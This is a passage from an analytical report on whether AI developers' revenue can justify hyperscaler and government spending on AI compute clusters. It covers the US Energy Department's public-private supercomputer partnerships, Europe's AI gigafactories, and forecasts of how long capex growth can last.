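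Anthropic and OpenAI's combined third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $108 billion a year, or about $124 billion if OpenAI's partner sales are scaled up. These two companies alone therefore supply 70–80% of the requirement. The hyperscalers' own AI products have to supply the rest and may well do so, but it is hard to be sure. Microsoft's figure of $37 billion a year for AI revenue probably includes rent from OpenAI, and some clusters make money by improving advertisements, which no company reports as AI revenue. The requirement is also too low because it leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and the specialist clouds, which the same customers have to pay for.

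The spending of 2025 therefore looks roughly affordable, but the later spending is a much larger bet. S&P Global Ratings expects capex above $1.3 trillion in 2027 for a group that includes Oracle and SpaceX. If three-quarters of that is for AI, the clusters of 2025, 2026 and 2027 together need about $940 billion a year from final customers, eight or nine times the current revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Their revenue would have to grow about 30% a quarter for two years to reach that level by late 2028. If other AI products and better advertising covered a third of the requirement, it would have to grow roughly 25% a quarter.

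Published estimates of the revenue needed vary widely, partly because they measure different things. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia estimated $600 billion in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He doubled the money spent on Nvidia's chips to include the rest of the data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies renting the computing could make a gross margin of 50%. This comes to two dollars of sales for each dollar of capital spending. The figure in the five-year example is about $2.60 over the life of the chips, mostly because it includes a 10% return.

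The consultancy Bain estimated in 2025 that $500 billion of yearly capital spending would require $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030. It used the ratio of spending to revenue that cloud companies have sustained, which is a stricter test than earning back the cost of the clusters. JPMorgan's analysts estimated that only $650 billion a year would be needed for a 10% return on the investment they expected through 2030. Planned spending has since exceeded what both estimates assumed, so their ratios are now more useful than their totals.

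### Whether customers will keep paying more

The best evidence for building ahead of demand is that the cloud companies can't keep up with current demand. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had combined cloud revenue of $109.9 billion in the third quarter, up 56% from a year earlier (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). All three say customers are signing contracts faster than the companies can add capacity (Sean, 2026, *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*). Their backlogs of contracted sales were $578 billion at Amazon's cloud business, $677 billion at Microsoft and $561 billion at Google Cloud. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, believes it can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

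A company that waited for revenue before building would always be short of computing capacity. Anthropic ordered too little and spent $5 billion on expensive short-term rentals.

But much of the backlog is promised spending by OpenAI and Anthropic, so it isn't independent evidence that final customers will pay. The shortage also exists at today's prices. OpenAI spends about two dollars for each dollar it earns, and its customers would probably buy less if prices covered its full costs. This objection is weaker for Anthropic, which has higher revenue and is profitable on the adjusted measure. The customers Anthropic had a year ago now pay about nine times as much as they did then, and about 250 customers have each spent over $10 million in the past year.

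Serving those customers costs much less than they pay. Kahn reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving customers. It spent more than twice that on computing in the second quarter alone, so most of its computing went to other work, chiefly developing new models. A developer that cut back on this research to raise its profits would probably lose customers soon. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn at least partly because customers disliked its newest model, GPT-6.2.

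Sceptics can also point to the companies that buy AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that Bain had surveyed nearly 1,000 of them and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Yet Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the following quarter. Some customers may be disappointed while others buy more, and a survey that counts each company once would miss the few whose spending has grown enormously.

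Prices are falling as developers compete. Lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it would have risen at the same level of use without the cuts. The cuts would matter much more if customers' use of AI grew slowly.

If customers are only moving from OpenAI to its rivals, total demand for computing may keep growing, but that doesn't protect suppliers whose contracts are with OpenAI. Oracle's share of the signed contracts is about $300 billion, all of it from OpenAI. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Anthropic could use some of Oracle's clusters, but it would have little reason to pay the price OpenAI agreed to.

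The two developers' combined revenue grew 48% in the third quarter, well above the 30% a quarter that would cover spending through 2027. If growth slowed to 15% a quarter, their revenue would still triple in two years, to between $330 billion and $380 billion a year. That would cover about four-fifths of what the 2025 and 2026 clusters need from final customers, leaving nothing for the 2027 clusters.

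## Cases that mix public and private money

In late October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced plans for Lux at Oak Ridge and for Equinox and Solstice at Argonne, which fit neither spending regime. It wants companies to pay part of the cost of these machines and take part of the computing time. It is buying Discovery, Frontier's successor, in the usual way. If the shared arrangement works, a laboratory could host a machine it could not afford to buy.

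### The Energy Department's partnerships

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025), sharing the investment will cut the time it takes to set up a supercomputer from years to months.

| Machine | Chips | What the laboratory or department supplies | What companies supply | Planned start | Latest status |
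|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | AMD | The price, through a lease repaid from appropriations | The machine, in return for payment | 2028 | In development |
| Lux | Just over 4,000 from AMD | Building, staff and part of the investment | Part of the investment, and payment for computing time | Early 2026 | Running by November 2026 |
| Equinox | 10,000 from Nvidia | Space in an existing building | Not public in detail | First half of 2026 | Still in planning in mid-2026 |
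| Solstice | 100,000 from Nvidia | A site at Argonne | Not public in detail | No public date | Still in planning in mid-2026 |

Lux, which the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility operates for the department, has the clearest terms. It provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is a server with eight chips. Half of that time goes to the Genesis Mission. AMD and other partners pay for the other half at the rate the department charges for private work. A partner has to buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, a fifth of the paid time in that period, and can sign up for up to five years.

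Lux therefore has paying customers, which Oak Ridge's flagships mostly lack. But Lockwood understands that AMD pays on some sort of cost-recovery basis. If so, the income helps run Lux but leaves no profit for a larger successor.

Accounts conflict on who paid for the Lux and Discovery hardware. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, which relies on a Reuters report, says the companies are paying for both. That conflicts with Oak Ridge's request for lenders to finance Discovery. Oak Ridge says AMD is "co-investing" in Lux with the Department of Energy but gives no amounts.

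The department put public and private investment in Discovery and Lux at more than $1 billion. If Discovery costs about $500 million, that leaves about $500 million or more for Lux. But at the first Colossus's cost of about $35,000 per chip, Lux's hardware would cost about $140 million. The total probably also includes other expenses, such as buildings or several years of running costs.

Lux started late. AMD revised its estimate for the first funded projects to October 2026, and the machine entered the TOP500 in November, in 14th place. Lux still went from announcement to operation in a year, much faster than the six years a flagship takes. But it has about a fiftieth as many chips as the first Colossus, and AMD was already selling the chips Lux uses when the department announced the deal, so it is hard to know how much the partnership sped up the project.

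The Argonne machines have fallen further behind. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* said construction of Equinox would begin immediately. Marshall (2025), in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*, reported that it would start up in the first half of 2026. In mid-2026, Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages". Researchers may have benefited in the meantime, because Oracle also agreed to give them immediate access to AI chips it already had.

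Argonne describes the model as "shared investments and shared computing power", and NVIDIA says Solstice will include "industry investments and use cases". Neither description specifies who will own the machines, how the partners will divide computing time, or what happens if one of them withdraws.

### What the state might be paying for

In 2025 the department asked companies about building AI data centres on its land. It offered 110 acres at Argonne, with up to a gigawatt of power, and 100 acres at Oak Ridge, with up to 800 megawatts. After the main supercomputing conference that November, Lockwood guessed that under the Argonne deal a cloud company might build and run a commercial cluster on such a site and give the department some of the computing time. The laboratory would then spend its $100 million a year on power, space and cooling for the company's machine instead of on financing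 its own.

He called this speculation and said that hardly anyone at the conference knew what the partnerships meant, but the sums are plausible. At $80 per megawatt-hour, $100 million a year buys about 140 megawatts of continuous power, somewhat less than 100,000 Blackwell chips and their servers would probably use. A laboratory could therefore pay most of the electricity bill for a machine that costs ten times as much as any it has bought.

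Lockwood expected such deals to spread costs without lowering them, and he worried about where the laboratory's share would come from. If it came from the budget for the next flagship, the department would be supporting a commercial cluster next door while its own scientific machines slowly shrank.

The Next Platform instead expects the department to rent part of each machine under these deals, probably for more than owning it would cost. It guessed that Solstice would cost $6 billion, most of the Office of Science's annual budget. It also counted Discovery among the partnerships, but the department's announcement contradicts this.

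Lux fits neither account well. The laboratory runs the machine, and the company pays for time on it. Oak Ridge may have been able to insist on this arrangement because Lux is small. A company that puts up billions of dollars will probably want more control.

### Argonne's $6 billion request

On 21 July 2026, Argonne asked companies and universities how they could help build, pay for and use a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation". Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reports that the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months, and that Argonne wants to avoid using taxpayers' money for most of it. The laboratory also invited responses from organisations that might sponsor or reserve computing time.

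*Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) adds that the centre would have about 100,000 chips. Nvidia had agreed to supply them, but Argonne still needed one or more partners to provide the infrastructure.

That description matches Solstice in size, location and chip supplier, so the centre is probably Solstice under a new name or a replacement for it. Nine months earlier, Oracle had seemed to be the infrastructure partner. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* page still listed Oracle as a partner in July, so it may not have left. But S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating twelve days before the request, and a downgraded company has good reason to let others provide the money. The timing is weak evidence that the downgrade mattered, because Equinox was already late by then.

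Replies were due on 21 August, and no investor seems to have come forward publicly since. A request for information is not binding, and a laboratory can take many months to go from one to a contract. Still, the department announced the project in 2025 as a way to build faster, and by late 2026 it was looking for most of the money.

An investor would want to know who will pay for the computing time. Earning a 10% return on the $6 billion over five years would require about $1.6 billion a year, or $1.80 per chip per hour, before electricity and staff. If scientists used half of the time for free, as Genesis projects do on Lux, other customers would have to pay $3.60 per chip per hour for the rest.

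Alternatively, the department could pay for the scientists' half. That would cost about $790 million a year, more than 70% of the budget of its entire computing research programme. Private finance means the department doesn't have to find $6 billion at once, but the procurement ceiling then becomes a limit on how much time it can rent.

In its reply to Argonne, CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 research computing organisations, asked for an affordable tier for academic researchers and students, and for smaller institutions to be able to reserve time as a group. An affordable tier lowers the investors' return unless someone else covers the difference, and CASC didn't propose who should.

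### What companies have pledged to the Genesis Mission

On 8 October 2026, the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, together about 70% of the total. The October figure may include the more than $800 million in commitments that the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced in July.

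The pledges are about five times what the Senate's draft would let three of the department's offices spend on Genesis in a year. But the companies set the value of their own contributions and can spread them over several years. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that Microsoft promised $60 million, with $40 million in cloud credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and support.

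Giving away access to a model also costs much less than the access sells for. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's costs were similar and its whole pledge were model access, providing $200 million of access would cost about $30 million. Chips and cloud computing are more expensive to give away while customers are waiting to buy them.

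The companies hope their contributions will eventually bring in revenue. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes Nilanjan Sengupta of the consultancy Thoughtworks, who said of the contributions that "there is an opportunity cost, and then the revenue will flow". Scientists who learn to work with one company's tools may become its customers or persuade their agencies to buy from it.

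A company cutting costs in a slump would find free credits easier to drop than a paying customer, so the pledges are most likely to shrink when AI companies are short of money, unless the department has made them binding. For a separate Genesis research competition worth $293 million, the department required large teams to include a private partner. Lockwood says it also asked collaborators for legally binding letters of commitment, whereas earlier competitions had accepted looser letters of support.

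### Europe's AI gigafactories

The European Union is trying a more formal version of the same idea. EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers, wants private consortia to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". According to Lockwood, EuroHPC pays 17% of the capital costs, the host countries pay 17%, and the consortium pays the other 66% plus all the operating costs. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment, which is nearly the same ratio.

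If all seven projects go ahead, they will average €4.3 billion (about $4.9 billion) each, eight times the price of El Capitan. The public third alone, about $1.6 billion per project, is well over twice El Capitan's price. Private money has led governments to consider larger machines, and it may also have made them willing to spend more of their own money.

EuroHPC and several countries will jointly buy computing time from the winners, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* describes these purchases as a "strong public anchor" for the larger private investment and reports that 18 countries have signed up. An anchor customer makes lenders more willing to lend because part of the revenue is safe. Lockwood, however, thinks the projects look more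 like a public subsidy for private companies.

EuroHPC hasn't yet made any awards in its AI gigafactory tender, which it opened on 30 July 2026. The original deadline was 12 November, but EuroHPC extended it a week beforehand. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists deadlines of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. Woollacott's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reported in the summer that decisions would come by early 2027, with construction later that year and operations within 18 months. The decisions will probably be delayed too.

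### Private clusters that lean on states

Even the clusters that companies build for themselves depend partly on governments, which invest in the companies, buy their services, reduce their taxes and lend to their suppliers.

Governments are still small customers for AI companies. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together, those contracts equal about 0.1% of the four largest hyperscalers' planned capex for 2026. Military orders could keep a young AI developer in business through a bad year, but they couldn't fund construction at the current rate.

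Tax rules matter more. A US law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips and servers from their taxable profit in the year they start using it. At the federal tax rate of 21%, a profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips saves $2.1 billion in tax that year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $420 million a year. The total is the same, but getting it early is worth about $350 million to a company with a 10% cost of capital, and leaves an extra $1.7 billion in cash for building in the first year.

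This support doesn't steady spending. A company that cuts its orders gets a smaller deduction, and a company without taxable profits can't use the deduction straight away. The tax rule therefore adds most to the hyperscalers' budgets in good years.

Government loans are different because the lender commits its money before any slump begins. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years to match the electricity its data centres use. The loan pays for a power station, not a cluster, but taxpayers share the risk if demand for that power is lower than expected.

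Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, put money directly into AI clusters. In January 2025 OpenAI named MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, as one of the four initial shareholders in Stargate, along with SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI. Abu Dhabi's wealth comes mainly from oil, so it wouldn't disappear if AI revenue fell short. A fund like MGX could keep investing after private shareholders had stopped, and might even get better terms. But it also invests for a return and has no obligation to rescue a failing project.

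China's government has gone furthest in directing construction. In 2022 it launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme that steers data centres toward eight regional hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap power. Local governments then encouraged a wave of AI data centres. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese news reports that up to 80% of the newly built computing capacity was unused. Demand has grown much since then, so the figure may be out of date, but it suggests that state direction can sustain spending on construction after customer demand no longer justifies it.

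### What a mixed regime inherits

Each funder's limits affect a mixed project in proportion to the share that funder pays. Suppose Argonne's centre needs $1.6 billion a year and the department commits to paying $300 million of that. At a 10% return over five years, lenders could safely advance about $1.1 billion against the department's payments. The other $4.9 billion in loans would depend on the revenue they expect from commercial customers. The procurement ceiling would no longer limit the project, but more than four-fifths of its funding would depend on investors' confidence in AI.

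If commercial revenue then fell by half, the centre's total income would fall by about 40%, so the department's payments would reduce the loss only slightly. With a public share of a third, as in Europe, the fall would be about 33%. A government can sustain a project through a severe slump only by paying for most of it, and the project is then limited by the government's budget again.

A government could also step in after the slump has started. It might buy unused clusters, guarantee their owners' debts or rent the clusters for its scientists. This would cost less than building new ones, and a laboratory that had waited years for chips might get them at once. But legislators might also have lost faith in AI by then.

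Even before a slump, the contracts would show a good deal about whether a project is closer to a government-funded machine or a revenue-funded one. A government that must pay for a fixed amount of computing time for ten years, used or not, gives lenders much more protection than one that can leave whenever its legislature does not approve the money. It also matters who gets the machine if the private partner goes bankrupt. If the laboratory can take it over, the computing can continue even if the investors lose everything.

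A boom also tests these partnerships, because when commercial customers will pay high prices, a private partner has a reason to delay a public project or to give scientists as little computing time as the contract allows. Solstice has made slow progress in a year when AI companies badly needed computing. If Argonne finds its $6 billion only when demand elsewhere weakens, public partnerships might partly offset the commercial cycle, because companies would turn to them when they had chips to spare. If investors also stay away in a slump, the partnerships depend on brief periods when money is plentiful but chips are not too scarce.

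Europe's tender should give the earliest evidence. If several consortia bid with their financing in place, that would show that a public commitment to cover a third of the capital is enough to attract the rest. A shortage of bids would be harder to interpret, since investors may dislike the operating costs or the European market without having lost faith in AI. A clearer sign of lost faith would be a consortium that had its money ready but withdrew after AI shares fell.

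## The case that AI spending can grow for longer

Companies pay for most of the largest clusters, even in Europe's shared projects, so the growth of AI computing depends on how long they can keep spending more. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, 1.8 times as much as in 2025. The case that this growth can outlast the growth of supercomputer budgets has four premises:

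- (a) A cluster that earns money can justify a larger one.
- (b) Better models bring in users and revenue, which pay for more computing.
- (c) Several rich companies decide separately, so no single vote can stop the growth.
- (d) Rivalry punishes the company that stops first.

### Whether one cluster can justify the next

In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for premise (a) in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that the cluster for OpenAI's GPT-4 model cost about $500 million and that Microsoft and OpenAI were earning billions of dollars a year from AI. Each tenfold increase in investment had seemed to pay off so far, so he expected companies to keep betting on the next one.

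But even if a cluster is profitable, a larger one may not be worth building. Suppose a $10 billion cluster would bring in $4 billion a year after running costs, and a $20 billion cluster would bring in $6 billion. If the hardware lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, the clusters have to earn about $2.6 billion and $5.3 billion a year. Both would earn enough, but the second $10 billion of spending would add only $2 billion a year, less than the $2.6 billion needed to justify it. The company should therefore build the smaller cluster, even though the larger one would also be profitable.

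Companies that keep building past this point are in what S&P Global calls the overshoot phase of an investment boom. In the digest phase that follows, they invest less for a while.

The best evidence that the hyperscalers have not yet built too much is the price of extra computing. Anthropic paid much more for short-term capacity in 2026 than it pays under long contracts, so the capacity of another cluster would have sold at a good price. But that price applies only to a modest addition and doesn't show what computing would be worth if the companies doubled the supply.

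Companies also have less spare money than they did. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* argued that hyperscalers could "comfortably accommodate" their AI spending because capex was a little over 16% of revenue, about the same as at telephone companies. In 2026 the ratio ranges from 25% at Amazon to 86% at Oracle. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Arete Research projects a $600 billion funding gap. A company with profitable clusters can borrow to fill such a gap, so premise (a) still holds in late 2026. But it increasingly depends on lenders believing that the next cluster will be profitable.

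### Whether revenue has followed capability

Premise (b) is the reinforcing cycle that Pilz and colleagues describe. They say it started in the early 2020s, when companies trained models with commercial uses, such as GPT-3 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. These products attracted much more investment.

Revenue has grown about as fast as the cycle requires. OpenAI's annualized revenue was reportedly $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024. It reached $10 billion in June 2025 and about $50 billion in November 2026, doubling roughly every seven months over the whole period. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue equaled about 5% of the four largest hyperscalers' capex in late 2025 and about 15% a year later. Revenue is therefore growing faster than capex in percentage terms, but the dollar gap is still widening, because capex rose by about $330 billion in that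 year and the two developers' annualized revenue rose by less than $90 billion.

Models improved throughout this period, but developers also had more chips to serve customers with, and customers had more time to learn what AI was good for. Comparing companies gives clearer evidence of how much model quality matters. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn of 2026 after customers disliked its newest model, while Anthropic's had been growing quickly. This suggests that quality matters a great deal to customers, but they may care mostly about which model is best. If so, a developer with a better model takes revenue from a rival, and the industry gains less than its leading company does.

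Total revenue has grown too much for that to be the whole explanation. It is less clear whether customers can keep increasing their spending at this rate. *Who pays for AI's $2.6 trillion build-out?* (Estrada, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy BCG that companies would cover $1.8 trillion a year by 2030. That is 17 times what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn, so if all of it went to them, their revenue would have to double every year until then. Aschenbrenner argues that AI could earn enough by doing even a fraction of office work, because employers pay office workers tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide. That describes how large the market could be, but not how soon employers will reorganise their work to use AI.

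### Separate decisions with shared causes

Congress can halt an American flagship supercomputer by refusing one appropriation. No board or legislature can halt spending by all the hyperscalers. When Meta cut its capex in 2023, the group's total in Vanguard's series fell only from $159 billion to $154 billion, and it rose to $241 billion in 2024.

Having several companies decide separately protects total AI spending only if they would stop for different reasons. Suppose each of four companies has a 10% chance of halting its expansion in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all four halt together is one in 10,000. If half of each company's risk comes from a shared cause, such as lenders refusing to lend, the chance rises to about one in 20. The hyperscalers share lenders and investors, and several rely on OpenAI and Anthropic for much of their contracted revenue.

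Companies outside the United States make the group of large spenders somewhat more diverse. The research firm TrendForce follows nine large cloud providers, four of them Chinese, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu have largely different customers from the American companies and might keep building after American lenders lost confidence.

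Government supercomputers had several independent buyers too. The United States, Japan, China and the European countries each set their own budgets, so no single vote could have stopped them all. Having several buyers helped the field survive, but budgets still grew slowly. Premise (c) is therefore a reason to think that AI spending won't stop by accident, but it gives no reason to expect growth, which has to come from revenue or rivalry.

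### Whether stopping first is costly

Many people close to the industry describe the spending as a race. Baron Fung of the market research firm Dell'Oro Group calls it "an investment race" in Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026), and Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) says the big technology companies are trying to dominate a young market. In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to spend $200 billion that year, while analysts had expected about $147 billion, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*. Amazon has since raised the plan to about $220 billion.

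These examples show that companies feel pressure to build, but not that a company suffers when it stops. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals are better evidence of that, because the company needed them after ordering too little computing. Apple is a possible counterexample. *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) called it the "biggest wildcard" among the large technology companies because analysts expected it to spend comparatively little. But Apple mainly sells devices and doesn't rent out computing, so it has less to lose by staying out than Amazon or Microsoft would.

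Investors can also punish a company for continuing. Meta's share price nearly tripled in 2023, the year it cut its capex. *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) reports unease over the spending plans announced that February. Alphabet's shares fell sharply in October, after a quarter in which its capex exceeded its operating cash flow. A hyperscaler can ignore its investors for years if it pays from its own cash, but not if it has to borrow or sell shares. So premise (d) was stronger when the companies still paid for almost everything themselves.

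Rivalry also raises the price of what the companies buy. In July 2026 the bank Morgan Stanley raised its capex forecasts for 2027 and 2028, partly because AI chips had become about 20% more expensive, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍* (2026). If hardware is 60% of capex, that price rise adds 12% to capex without adding any computing power.

### How long growth could continue

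If spending by the four largest hyperscalers kept growing at 1.8× a year from $740 billion in 2026, it would reach $7.8 trillion in 2030. That is more than the yearly output of any country except the United States and China, according to the IMF figures for 2025 in MUFG's *AI Capex Demands Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025).

World output was roughly $115 trillion in 2025. If it grows 5% a year in dollars and the four companies' spending grows 1.8× a year, their spending would rise from 0.6% of world output in 2026 to about 5%, or $7.8 trillion, in 2030. That is almost twice the roughly $4 trillion a year that all American businesses now invest. Growth at 1.8× a year has to end before about 2033, because by then the four companies would be spending more than the whole world invests in everything, including housing and roads, even allowing for growth in that total.

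Aschenbrenner looked for historical precedents. The Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of American output in their peak years. Private investment in British railways between 1841 and 1850 added up to about 40% of a year's British output, or an average of 4% a year. The table uses 4% of world output as a rough limit:

| Growth in spending per year | Spending in 2030 | Year in which it passes 4% of world output |
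|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.5 trillion | 2041 |
| 41%, the average since 2020 | $2.9 trillion | 2033 |
| 80%, the rate in 2026 | $7.8 trillion | 2030 |

This limit may be too generous, because the four companies are American and build mainly in the United States. If their spending grows 1.8× a year, it will reach 4% of American output in 2027. But they sell and borrow worldwide, so American output alone is probably too strict a limit.

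AI spending may not grow for more years than supercomputer spending did. The real price of a flagship government machine rose about 6% a year for 47 years, and no company can raise its capex by 80% a year for nearly that long. But companies can raise spending further before they have to stop. Flagship prices rose 16-fold over the whole period, while hyperscaler capex has already risen eightfold in the six years since 2020.

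### What analysts expect

Financial analysts expect the rapid growth to be nearly over by 2028. In Vanguard's summary of their forecasts, hyperscaler capex rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

The newer forecast of $5.8 trillion for five hyperscalers over 2026–2030 implies only slightly more growth. Subtracting $777 billion for 2026 leaves about $5.0 trillion for the next four years. Ryan Hammond's team at Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). If that is right, the remaining $3.8 trillion for 2028–2030 implies growth of only about 3% a year after 2027. If spending in 2027 is $1.1 trillion instead, the implied growth is about 9% a year.

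Growth driven by spending could therefore end without a crash. The companies would still be buying more than $1 trillion of equipment and buildings every year, and chips would still improve. If performance per dollar kept rising 1.36× a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found, the same budget would buy 2.5 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2027. If spending also grew 1.8× a year, the 2030 budget would buy about 15 times as much as the 2027 budget.

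The largest single cluster could keep growing for a while after total spending levelled off, if companies concentrated their money on fewer sites. Pilz and colleagues project a 2030 system with $200 billion of hardware, which would need a facility costing another $90 billion. Together, these costs are about a quarter of the capex that analysts expect from all the hyperscalers in 2030. A single company would have to devote most of a year's budget to the system or spread the cost over several years.

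Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* forecasts continued growth in capex for all data centres worldwide, whoever owns them. This capex was $726 billion in 2025 and will probably reach about $1.1 trillion in 2026, so $3 trillion in 2030 implies growth of almost 30% a year after 2026. Part of the difference from forecasts of a plateau may come from smaller cloud companies and governments, which the forecasts for hyperscalers leave out.

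The main argument against the forecasts of a plateau is that analysts have repeatedly raised them. According to Otto, analysts in January 2026 expected Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft to spend a combined $500 billion or slightly less that year. By early February, the four companies other than Apple had announced plans to spend about $650 billion, and by October as much as $740 billion. Longer-term forecasts have also risen. In the table, Goldman's figures come from Reuters' *Private infra, real estate capital to play larger financing role* (2026) and JPMorgan's from Fortune (2026).

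| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts compiled by S&P | Five hyperscalers, 2026–2030 | $5.3 trillion (August) | $5.8 trillion (December) |
| Goldman Sachs | Four hyperscalers, 2025–2030 | $4.5 trillion (spring) | $5.3 trillion (June) |
| JPMorgan | AI capex worldwide through 2030 | $5.1 trillion | $5.5 trillion (June) |
| Dell'Oro Group | Data-centre capex worldwide in 2030 | A little over half the later figure (January) | Over $3 trillion |

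Dell'Oro's forecasting record is especially poor. In early 2025 it expected worldwide data-centre capex to reach $1 trillion a year by 2029, but spending is likely to pass that level in 2026. Companies also give analysts little guidance about distant years, and analysts often let growth fade in their models, so the plateau in their forecasts may partly reflect that habit.

But even continued revisions wouldn't support growth at 1.8× a year. Spending at that rate would total $16.6 trillion over 2026–2030, almost three times the current forecast. If analysts raised the five-year total by $0.5 trillion every four months for a year, it would reach $7.3 trillion. Spending could then grow by about 32% a year, to $2.4 trillion in 2030. Analysts also count higher chip prices as growth in their revisions. And those who raise their forecasts because companies have announced larger plans will keep doing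 so until the companies change course, so a run of upward revisions gives little warning of a peak.

### Earlier forecasts of how long growth would last

People have tried to forecast the end of this growth since at least 2018. In May of that year, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", showed that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012. OpenAI thought cost would eventually limit the trend, but that growth could continue for "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough. It considered the absolute limits far away because the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to last another five years.

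*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, July 2018) estimated how long spending on the largest AI experiments could keep growing at the same rate. Carey put the cost of the largest so far, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, at about $10 million. The computation used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold a year but also getting cheaper, so their cost was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of about $20 billion. If that was the most a company could spend on one experiment, companies could keep up with the trend for another 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could keep up for five or six years by spending $200 billion, about 1% of national output, and much cheaper specialised chips might extend the trend to ten years.

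The trend ended sooner than in either forecast. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the computation used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, used roughly 130 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had five years earlier, based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If computation had grown tenfold each year, GPT-4 would have used 100,000 times as much.

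Training runs fell below the trend before companies had reached Carey's spending limit. In 2021, a run large enough to return to the trend would have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion, which Google or Amazon could have afforded. But GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5–12 million, and companies were apparently unwilling to pay a hundred times more before they had a product that could earn it back. Spending therefore doesn't keep growing just because companies can afford a larger cluster, which supports premises (a) and (b).

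Carey's estimate of what companies could afford is also out of date. Amazon's capex in 2026 is eleven times Carey's $20 billion limit. A single experiment still costs less than $20 billion. Using all of Colossus 2 for three months would account for about $1.8 billion of its price if the site lasted five years. But the budgets that fund experiments have grown tenfold, which Carey's calculation didn't allow for.

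*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) also concluded that growth at OpenAI's rate couldn't last long. That was correct, but slower growth, at four- to fivefold a year, was enough to produce the clusters of 2026.

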